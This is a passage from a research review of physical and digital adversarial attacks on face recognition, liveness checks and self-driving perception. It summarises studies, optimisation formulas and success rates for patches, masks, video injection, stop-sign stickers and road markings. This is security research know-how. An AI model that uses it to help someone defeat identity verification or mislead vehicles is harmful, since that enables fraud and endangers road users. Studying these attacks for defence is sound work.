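The more recent physical studies mostly concern dodging. At a locked door or on a phone, dodging only keeps the wearer out. Dodging matters more when a system searches a crowd for people on a watchlist or when someone wants to avoid surveillance.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, made a grey forehead patch without using any network's weights. Their greedy search tried random additions to the pattern and kept whichever one most reduced ArcFace's similarity score. Ten people then wore the patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the gallery of faces. FaceNet, which was not used in the search, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. The paper reports results in outdoor daylight, although its limitations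 section describes the physical test as indoor.

The higher figure for FaceNet overstates the effect of the pattern, because covering the forehead already disturbs that network. In a digital comparison, a piece of another person's forehead, with no optimisation, defeated FaceNet for 68.2% of pairs and ArcFace for only 5.7%. The computed patch raised these figures to 86.4% and 80.7%. The ArcFace result is therefore much better evidence that the pattern itself matters.

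The share of frames in which an attack succeeds also matters differently for impersonation and evasion. If a system accepts a person as soon as one frame matches, an impersonator needs only one successful frame, as in the projector test. Someone evading a watchlist has to succeed in nearly every frame. ArcFace still recognised the wearers in about a third of frames, which could be enough to identify them if a camera records them for a minute.

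Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed the patch on a smartphone held near the mouth. They computed it on three open networks and tested it on a commercial face recognition camera. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each version of the attack, and the camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% of attempts with one version and 56% with the other. Older attacks displayed in the same way reached 24% to 28%. Plain black or white screens and random patterns did not stop the camera from recognising people, so covering part of the face with the phone does not explain the result. The researchers tested only one camera and did not test proprietary defences.

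Face paint fooled recognition networks far less often on real faces than in simulated images. Borsukiewicz and colleagues photographed 20 people with and without painted patterns, in 1,120 pictures, and tested ten networks. The networks' average accuracy was 26.2% on images that a generator had altered to show the most effective pattern. It was 80.2% on real painted faces, compared with 94.9% with a random pattern and 99.5% without paint. Accuracy on real faces with the most effective pattern ranged from 48.7% on one version of FaceNet to 97.2% on another convolutional network. The paint moved the similarity scores towards the threshold on every network, but often not far enough to cross it. However, the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which makes recognition easier than it would be in a street.

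### Liveness checks and how to test them

A liveness check, also called presentation attack detection, tests whether a live face is in front of the camera. Some systems ask the user to blink or turn their head. Others look for traces of a printed page or a screen, such as its texture or reflections. A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, so it can distinguish a flat photograph from a real face. Infrared cameras help because ink and screens look different from skin in infrared light.

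Depth and infrared sensors catch flat patches even when the patches blend in with the face in visible light, as Yang and colleagues illustrate. A shaped mask has roughly the right depth and looks more like a face to all three kinds of sensor. Infrared recognition may also have its own weaknesses. Companies use it widely for access control and often assume it is safer. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) call this an untested hypothesis and design physical attacks to examine it.

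Glasses, patches and projected light also give the attacker an advantage over using a photograph of the victim, because the person in front of the camera is alive, blinks and follows instructions. A liveness check has to detect the added pattern, since the rest of the face is real.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, uses two main error rates: the share of attacks of a given type that the check accepts as genuine, and the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. Testers have to report both, since a check that rejected everyone would stop every attack. The US standards institute NIST has used the same two rates to compare software detectors. A low error rate for photographs and video replays does not imply a low rate for adversarial masks, so each type of attack needs its own test.

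Four commercial liveness services accepted 41, 46, 48 and 48 of the 50 masked faces, so their error rates on the first of these measures were 82% to 96%. But to get in, an attacker has to pass both recognition and liveness in the same attempt. If 60% of attempts passed recognition, 80% passed liveness, and the failures were unrelated, only 48% would pass both.

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested two phones and two access-control systems, all of which had several sensors. The masks fooled one device in 23 of 50 attempts and the others in 6, 7 and 3 of 10. Because these attacks succeeded against whole systems, they are the strongest published evidence here that a computed pattern can defeat recognition and liveness checks together. The rates from only 10 attempts are uncertain, and 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The paper does not name the devices,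 so outsiders cannot check whether the makers have since fixed the weakness.

Tests of this kind are rare. Yang and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier physical attacks, only one of which had been tested against a commercial liveness check. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that checks designed for photographs and masks would not stop projected light, but left testing this for later work.

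### Tests on phones

The best-known phone test comes from RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University. According to *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021), RealAI's team tried printed adversarial glasses on 20 phones and unlocked 19 of them within 15 minutes. Those 19 were Android phones from five Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to flagships, and the other was an iPhone 11. The team also reportedly passed the face checks of some government and financial apps and opened a bank account online in somebody else's name.

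This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Kang's short news report omits how many attempts each phone took, how the team chose the phones, and whether a plain photograph of the owner would have worked. Some of the researchers behind the 3D masks were also affiliated with RealAI, so the two tests are not fully independent.

The missing comparison with a photograph matters because a photograph alone could unlock many phones of that period. Android Authority's *Face unlock easily defeated with photo in over 30 smartphone models* (2019) describes a test by the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond, in which a good photograph of the owner unlocked 42 of 110 devices. Unlocking such a phone with an adversarial pattern would reveal little about the recognition network, because the phone had no effective liveness check.

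Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that testers at the British consumer organisation Which? can still bypass face unlock on many new phones from major brands. The exceptions are iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few high-end Android models, so a result on one phone is weak evidence about phones in general.

Apple's Face ID has resisted impersonation better in these tests, but it can still be fooled. The Next Web's *Researchers break iPhone's FaceID by putting modified glasses on unconscious people* (2019) describes how researchers from the Chinese technology company Tencent unlocked an iPhone with its owner's own face. The glasses deceived the liveness check without an adversarial pattern, but the attack required the owner to be unconscious. In the face-paint study, several participants could not unlock their own phones with Face ID while painted,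 which is a nuisance but gives nobody else access. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that a strict threshold may explain these lockouts, since it makes dodging easier.

### Feeding in a video instead

An attacker who can replace the camera's output avoids all these physical difficulties. In an injection attack, software sends the verification service a prepared image or video as though the camera had just recorded it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that attackers usually have to work through the camera because an operator can secure the connection behind it. That is reasonable for a terminal on an office wall, but in a remote identity check the camera and the device it is connected to belong to the customer, who may be the attacker.

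Injection restores most of the advantages of editing a file because the attacker chooses the pixel values directly. Printing, lighting and pose no longer interfere, and perturbations of one or two levels become possible again, though compression, resizing and cropping can still weaken them. Many computers have no depth sensor, and a sensor offers protection only if the service can tell that the depth data came from it. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only what someone presents to the camera, so a good result under that standard does not show that a service can resist injection.

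A better defence is to verify where the video came from. For instance, a phone can sign the data from its camera with a key that other software can't read. Asking the user to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head at a random moment, stops a recording made in advance but not a deepfake that follows the instructions in real time.

An attacker who can inject video seldom needs an adversarial perturbation, because a deepfake of the victim already looks like the victim to both the network and any human reviewer. A perturbation would be more useful for hiding signs of manipulation from a deepfake detector, or for making the network match the attacker's own face to the victim's while a human reviewer still sees the attacker.

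In the dating-app attack by Kim and colleagues, the face at the camera was real, so a liveness check had nothing to detect. A service can prevent such attacks by taking its reference picture from a source the user cannot edit, such as the chip in a passport.

### Recorded fraud

No publicly documented case of face-verification fraud is known to have involved an adversarial perturbation. The successful attacks described here were all tests by researchers or consumer organisations.

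Higher figures for deepfake or injection fraud would show that remote face checks are under attack, but not that attackers exploit the sensitivity of convolutional networks to small changes. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish adversarial perturbations from spoofing with physical objects and from digital manipulation with generative models. An injected deepfake counts as an injection attack with a manipulated face, whether or not anyone has added a perturbation to it.

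The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that these attacks don't happen. A small perturbation in an injected file would be hard to see, and an investigator who found a deepfake would have little reason to look for a perturbation as well. Visible glasses or masks would be easier to recognise afterwards if the service had kept the images. Criminals also have little reason to compute a pattern when a photograph or a deepfake will do, and that may explain the absence of cases better than the networks' resistance to attack.

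## How altered signs and roads mislead driving perception

A car's camera is harder to fool than the camera in a phone or a door terminal because it moves. As the car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the image and its angle changes, but an attacker who has put stickers on the sign cannot adjust them. However, the sign stands unattended in a public place, so the attacker never has to touch the car. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could keep working under these conditions, and most of the evidence for concern comes from the experiments that followed.

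### What a car does with its camera images

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists attacks on tasks including sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and the mapping a car uses to locate itself. A sign classifier receives an image cropped to one sign and returns a label, such as "stop". An object detector receives the whole frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A lane detector returns the position of the lane lines, which the car uses to stay in its lane.

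In a modular system, separate planning and control software uses the perception results. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) contrast this design with end-to-end systems, in which a single network, usually convolutional, turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration.

A detector has to find the sign as well as label it, and it rarely places its boxes exactly. Researchers score a box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. If the correct box is 40 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the score is 30/50 = 0.6, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. But the attacker's pattern is then 10 pixels from its expected position in the box, a shift large enough to defeat the image-specific perturbations in Park and colleagues' tests.

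A car also records many frames of the same sign. Its software can track the sign across frames or take a majority vote over recent ones, so a mistake in one frame may not matter.

### The claim that nobody needs to worry

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a perturbed sign would fool a detector only from a small range of distances. They perturbed photographs of stop signs to defeat YOLO, a widely used detector. They allowed the one-step attack to change pixel values by up to 51 levels out of 255, so the changes were plainly visible. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO still detected a stop sign.

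| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| The 2013 optimiser | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved detection at half a metre, and none had any effect at 1.5 metres, though YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance too. When the researchers instead computed the one-step perturbation on a sign classifier, detection fell at both distances, from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They suggest that this pattern was coarser and so easier to see from farther away.

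Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a majority vote over the frames would be enough to protect a car.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in its paper's title. The attacks did not account for distance or angle, and the researchers acknowledge that their method wasted effort changing outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They left open whether someone could design a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

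### Optimising over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to design one. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image or surface x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here x is the original, y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is one viewing condition, such as a certain distance, rotation and brightness. E is the average over conditions drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses. The first term rewards a high probability of the wrong label. The second penalises the colour difference d between the altered and original versions under the same condition, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

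Suppose the attacker wants a pattern to work at three distances. One pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 98% at the first distance but 5% at the other two, while another gives it 70% at all three. An attacker who optimized only for the first distance would choose the first pattern. Expectation over transformation uses the average logarithm of the wrong label's probability across all three distances. This average is −2.0 for the first pattern and −0.36 for the second, so an attacker using this method would choose the second.

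At each step, the attacker samples a batch of random conditions, computes the gradient under each and moves in the average direction. For a solid object, each condition includes a viewpoint from which the object is rendered. Each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those colours.

In digital tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the altered images received the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random conditions. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier whose weights they knew labelled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and "turtle" in only 2%. It gave a printed baseball the chosen label, "espresso", in 59% of photographs.

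A perturbation generally has to be larger to work under more conditions. As measured in one study, the average colour difference per pixel was about a hundred times as large for simulated 3D objects as for flat images. This is one reason perturbations that still work on a road tend to be visible.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to real road signs. They looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

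λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ].

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the change on the sign and lets the attacker shape it like graffiti. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and comes from the work on adversarial glasses. The last term is the average loss J for the wrong label over many images xᵢ of the sign, where Tᵢ turns or shrinks the perturbation to match the sign in each image. Some of these images were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects.

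To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The pixels that still changed marked the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then computed the final pattern for those areas only.

The method produced black and white stickers that were easy to see but resembled ordinary vandalism. With the stickers on a real stop sign, the target classifier gave the chosen wrong label in all stationary test images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. On a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames. The researchers knew the weights of both classifiers.

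Both classifiers received images already cropped to the sign and shrunk to 32 pixels square. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) objected that no car works this way. Accurate cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, and the attacker has to change fewer pixels in a small image. A detector also uses some of the sign's surroundings. The researchers ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

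That objection held for these stickers but not for detectors in general. Later that year, three of the same researchers fooled both detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports patterns that work across video sequences and on physical objects, though only with large perturbations.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports video tests of a hiding attack, which keeps a detector from recognizing a real sign. A printed poster over the sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed for, in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor frames. The paper also gives early results for an appearing attack, in which harmless-looking stickers made the detector report objects that were not there.

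These rates determine whether a majority vote helps. If a system votes over five frames and the errors are independent, an attack that causes errors in 40.2% of frames changes the result of the vote 32% of the time, but one that causes errors in 72.5% changes it 87% of the time. Real errors are not independent because neighbouring frames are similar, so voting changes the odds less than this. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) also found that tracking objects across frames makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully designed ones.

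### Lane lines and speed signs on production cars

Lane detectors can be attacked through markings on the road, which anyone can add. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent's Keen Security Lab described a physical test on a Tesla Model S. The team stuck three small patches on the road at an intersection, and the car's automatic steering followed the false line they formed towards the oncoming lane. The patches were visible but easy to overlook. Making the system miss a real lane line took much more conspicuous markings. The test showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it works.

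A year later, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. The camera in two 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85. Because the tape visibly made the 3 look more like an 8, this misreading is weaker evidence of hidden sensitivity to tiny changes than the stop-sign stickers are. A newer version of the same supplier's camera did not make the mistake.

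*Dirty Road Can Attack*, which Sato, Shen and colleagues published in 2021, studies lane keeping more systematically. They computed a pattern for a patch of road that looks like dirt, so it is visible but not obviously an attack. They attacked OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. Each steering error changes what the camera records next, so they accounted for the car's motion when computing the pattern. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than a typical driver needs to react. Most of these tests added the patch to the images digitally.

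### Less conspicuous patches

A sticker in the middle of a sign may attract attention if it stays there for weeks. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead put a misleading pattern in a thin ring along the sign's edge, leaving the number or symbol uncovered. The ring's width was 4% of the image's shorter side, and it covered less than 10% of the pixels on average. They trained a generator to match the sign's colour and texture while lowering the classifier's average score for the correct label across small random changes in angle, size and brightness.

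The digital patches fooled four sign classifiers on 80.1% to 92.0% of test images. For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. The patches fooled the network they were computed for in 78.3% of photographs and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. The success rate fell with distance, perhaps partly because the prints were much smaller than real signs.

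These patches are less conspicuous than central stickers but not quasi-imperceptible. The training penalised colour differences only above 12 on a standard scale, and Ji and colleagues class differences of 10 or more as clearly noticeable. They measured concealment with image-similarity formulas rather than by asking people whether they noticed the patches. They also cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it, so the objection to the 2017 stickers applies too. The study shows that a pattern can fool a classifier without covering the symbol, but it does not show that the pattern would fool a detector in a moving car.

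### Small perturbations against end-to-end driving

An attacker who can edit the camera's data can again use nearly imperceptible changes. Zhang and colleagues computed one fixed perturbation for each of 14 short driving videos, limited to two levels out of 255 for simulated videos and five for real ones. Judging by the bird-photograph test, the changes were harder to see in the simulated videos.

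An end-to-end network returns numbers instead of labels, so the attacker tries to move a number in a chosen direction. For each frame x and each control, the loss is

L = (1/β) · exp( −d · (m(x + δ) − m(x)) / β ),

where m is the network's steering or acceleration output, d is +1 or −1 for the desired direction, and β sets how quickly the loss falls. The loss shrinks as the output moves the right way, so the search concentrates on the frames that have moved least. The attack adds up the losses over all frames and both controls, and gives more weight to whichever control is lagging. With equal weights, the average steering error on one network was 22.2° instead of 29.2°.

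On two networks trained with simulated driving, the perturbations turned the steering by 29.2° and 25.6° on average and raised the speed output by 22.3 and 19.6 km/h. On a third network, the averages were only 3.5° and 11.0 km/h. That network also uses optical flow, a record of how the image moves between frames, which the attack left unchanged. Since only the third network was tested on real videos, the smaller effect could come from the footage or the design.

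These errors are large, but the attacker has unusual advantages. The attack requires the network's weights, and the perturbations transferred poorly between the two simulator-trained networks. Each perturbation was "universal" only across the 15 to 66 frames of the video used to compute it, and an attacker on a real road would not have those frames in advance. Because the videos were recordings, a steering error never changed the next frame, so the tests measure output errors rather than where a car would have gone.

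### Striped patterns and depth

The newest finding concerns distance. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and finds the same point in both images. The point's distance is

Z = f · B / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and s is how far the point shifts from one image to the other. If f is 1,000 pixels, B is 0.2 metres and s is 10 pixels, the point is 20 metres away. On a surface with stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. If that doubles the shift to 20 pixels, the surface appears to be only 10 metres away.

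In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described how a team led by Sara Rampazzi tested this weakness in simulation and on a real vehicle. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern was physical and fully visible, and a small one in the right place could be enough to cause the error.

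The announcement gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attack is. It is also weak evidence about convolutional networks in particular, because conventional matching algorithms and AI models both made the same error. Rampazzi points out that ordinary repeated patterns, such as the stripes of a fence, can also cause the error, which makes it a safety problem even without an attacker. For conventional algorithms, her team proposes recognising repeating patterns and stopping the software from choosing the wrong match.

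## Whether a perception error changes what the car does

Most studies of altered signs and roads report detector-level success, the share of frames or photographs that a network gets wrong. But a car's software combines many frames to decide whether to brake, then receives new images from the car's new position. An attack has system-level success only if this process ends in a driving error, such as a missed stop or a needless one. The two rates can differ greatly, which is the main reason to doubt that altered signs endanger cars.

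### A simulated drive towards a stop sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this gap for hiding attacks on stop signs. They tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors, including the 2018 sticker attack on YOLO. They filmed full-size printed signs beside a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, to get a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges.

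They then put a virtual car in a driving simulator and randomly deleted its detections of the sign at the rates they had measured. The rest of the software resembled a real car's, with a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from OpenPilot. The test was closed-loop, because the car's own movement determined what it detected next.

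The stickers succeeded 71.2% of the time against YOLO v2, an early version of the detector, and the five combinations averaged about 45%. None of them made the car cross the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The 71.2% figure overstates the effect of the stickers. It averages all nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 also missed the unaltered sign. The average over the four nearer ranges is 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the sign with stickers slightly more often than the clean one.

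Distance also matters because of braking. A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

to stop. At 30 mph, which is 13.4 metres per second, and with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres. If the car has not begun to brake by then, it will cross the line whatever it detects afterwards. While it is still 40 metres away, on the other hand, missing the sign does no harm as long as it finds the sign soon enough.

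In one attack on YOLO v3, the detector found the altered sign in only 38.2% of frames between 25 and 20 metres away, but in 90.4% between 20 and 15 metres. Apollo's tracker drops an object only after six misses in a row. At a miss rate of 9.6%, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million, if the misses are independent. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance, so the car stopped.

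### An attack designed for the whole car

The same study shows that much of this protection came from the way earlier researchers had designed their patterns. They had optimised over many sign sizes, as expectation over transformation requires, but had drawn the sizes evenly from a wide range. When a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small in more frames than it appears large. Its width in the image doubles as the car drives the 20 metres from 40 metres away to 20, then doubles again over the next 10 metres. The number of frames in which the sign has width s is therefore proportional to 1/s².

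Wang and colleagues drew the sizes in that proportion. They included only sizes corresponding to the distances that matter, from the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign down to the braking distance. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLO v5 still detected the sign under one attack, before and after the redesign.

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
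|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and the detector had barely registered the redesigned sign by the time the car was that close. The car failed to stop at the line in all ten runs, and in 80% of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph it needs only about 10 metres, and the detector found the sign in time. The car stopped in every run until the researchers smoothed the pattern, after which it failed to stop in 10% of runs.

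The comparison covered six combinations of attack, detector and speed in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 72%. Changing only the proportions of the sizes gave a rate of 20%, and changing only the range gave 28%.

The original attack on YOLO v5 also caused violations when the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared. At 35 mph, it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with another system's settings. With hard braking, it caused none. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and at 35 to 40 metres YOLO v5 detected even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames. The detector's limited range may therefore explain some of these violations.

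Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. An earlier attack, a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs without redesign and in 82% with it. The finding that older attacks had no system-level effect therefore applies only to stop signs under the settings of the main test.

The redesigned attacks still require the detector's weights. No real car drove past the new signs, so their effect on driving was only simulated. The attacks do show that a tracker and a planner are not a defence by themselves, because an attacker can design attacks that account for them.

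### Tests on four production cars

A simulation leaves out whatever carmakers have built into their own products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, from best-selling brands in the United States. They computed three hiding attacks on each of two public detectors, so the attacks had to transfer to the cars' own systems to succeed. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

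The tests took place on the roof of a car park, with the cars moving at 5 mph and three runs for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver would have needed it. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked in all three runs of the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, which still read the altered speed limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

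Success on research models poorly predicted success on cars. The sticker attack, one of the two that worked, had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers (18.9%). The attack with the highest rate (89.8%) failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial vehicle.

Zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 71%. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, so these attacks are unlikely to work on most cars. It is harder to know what the two successes mean for drivers. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car they fooled, and they recorded only the display, so the tests do not show whether any of the cars would have driven differently.

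### Signs that a car remembers

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its position, whereas a tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. The three cars still reacted as though the sign were there. They call this spatial memorisation.

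Memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To make the car display a false sign, one success is enough. If there are k such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p independently of the others, the chances are

hiding: pᵏ  
appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table compares a strong hiding attack with a weak appearing attack.

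| Moments at which the car can store a sign | Hiding attack, 90% success at each | Appearing attack, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With 20 moments, the weak appearing attack is about seven times as likely to succeed as the strong hiding attack. If storing a sign takes a full second, a car would normally have fewer than 20. Wang and colleagues treat two to five as realistic at ordinary speeds. A car covers 50 metres in under four seconds at 30 mph, but takes 22 seconds at 5 mph. Their slow tests therefore gave the cars many more chances to detect each sign than a normal drive would, so some of the attacks that failed might do better on a road.

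Independence is a strong assumption here, as it was for majority votes over frames, since a pattern that fails in one second because of the light will probably fail in the next. If the outcome were the same at every moment of an approach, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, however many moments there were. Real success rates should lie between these figures and those in the table.

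This adjustment changes published results considerably. Wang and colleagues measured attack success in 5-metre ranges out to 30 metres, then combined the results using a version of the formulas that allows for the car's speed and the time it needs to store a sign. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the sticker attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another attack can either hide a sign or make one appear, with estimated success rates of 45.1% and 87.6% respectively. On detectors the attack was not computed for, the estimates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

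Memory probably does not explain why most of the attacks failed on the real cars. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. A simpler possibility is that the carmakers' detectors differ too much from the public ones for the patterns to transfer.

### Making a car stop for nothing

If appearing attacks are the easier kind, they deserve more attention than they got in the early road-sign studies. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents a new one. Two of the researchers also worked on both studies of hiding attacks, so its evidence is not fully independent of theirs.

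The DiffSign method uses an image generator to produce posters that look like street art or advertising but that a detector classifies as a chosen traffic sign. The generator's changes don't have to be small, and the posters are 60 centimetres square, so the attack is visible and relies on people not recognising a sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the posters contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so many of the others might find such a poster odd.

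In a closed-loop simulation, the false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Three versions of older attacks designed to make a sign appear never did, mainly because the detector recognised the new poster from up to 30 metres away but an older pattern only from about 15, which left the simulated car too little time to react. Briefly fooling the detector is therefore not always enough to change what the car does. A false sign has to appear early enough for the planner to act on it, and a real one has to stay hidden until it is too late to brake.

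Ma and colleagues also drove two production cars past their posters, ten times for each arrangement. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning about children crossing. The overall success rate was 97%, far higher than for hiding attacks on production cars, as we would expect from the argument from memory. But the attacks differed in method as well as aim, and the cars were probably different models.

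The 97% success rate was measured on real cars, but success again meant that the sign appeared on the display. Many cars only inform the driver of a speed limit, and a limit of 5 km/h on a fast road would look wrong to most people. The needless stops happened in simulation, so neither result shows a production car braking for a poster.

Attacks on steering, such as the dirty-road patch against OpenPilot, face fewer of these obstacles. Lane keeping needs a fresh estimate of the lane in every frame, so the car can't reuse a correct detection made 50 metres earlier.

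### End-to-end driving with several sensors

In a modular car, a separate tracker and planner can keep a detector's mistakes from affecting how the car drives. An end-to-end network lacks these stages, so it might react more strongly to a small change in the image, although other sensors might compensate. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two such networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Both combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The attacks altered only the camera images.

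One of the attacks resembles the small perturbations used against image classifiers. It adds faint traces of objects that are not there, changing each pixel value by at most four or eight levels out of 255. The researchers computed it without access to the driving networks.

They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

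| Network | Attacked frames | No attack | Limit of 4 levels | Limit of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | Every frame | 100 | 23.4 | 5.4 |
| Transfuser | Every 4th | 100 | 1.1 | 21.6 |
| Transfuser | Every 11th | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Interfuser | Every frame | 74.2 | 70 | 50 |
| Interfuser | Every 4th | 74.2 | 70 | 35 |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 74.2 | 42 | 42 |

Even the mildest attack on Transfuser, which affected about two frames per second, led to a score of 60, which corresponds to one collision with a vehicle. Interfuser seemed to lose few points in some tests, but its behaviour changed. Without an attack, it committed no offences but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Under an attack that left it with a score of 70, it finished the route but ran a red light. Sahu and colleagues attribute its smaller losses to a built-in safety controller that restricts what the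 network may do.

The results are irregular. Attacking every fourth frame within four levels did far more damage to Transfuser than attacking every frame within eight. The tests used a single 1,130-metre route, and one chance encounter with another vehicle can change a score by 40%. The table is good evidence that small changes to camera images can cause collisions when these networks drive, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would.

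The same study includes two attacks on the camera hardware, one of which uses sound to disturb the image stabiliser. Continuous blur of this kind reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13. Because the blur is easy to see, this result provides little evidence about sensitivity to small perturbations, but it shows how much these networks depend on their cameras.

### Whether lidar and maps help

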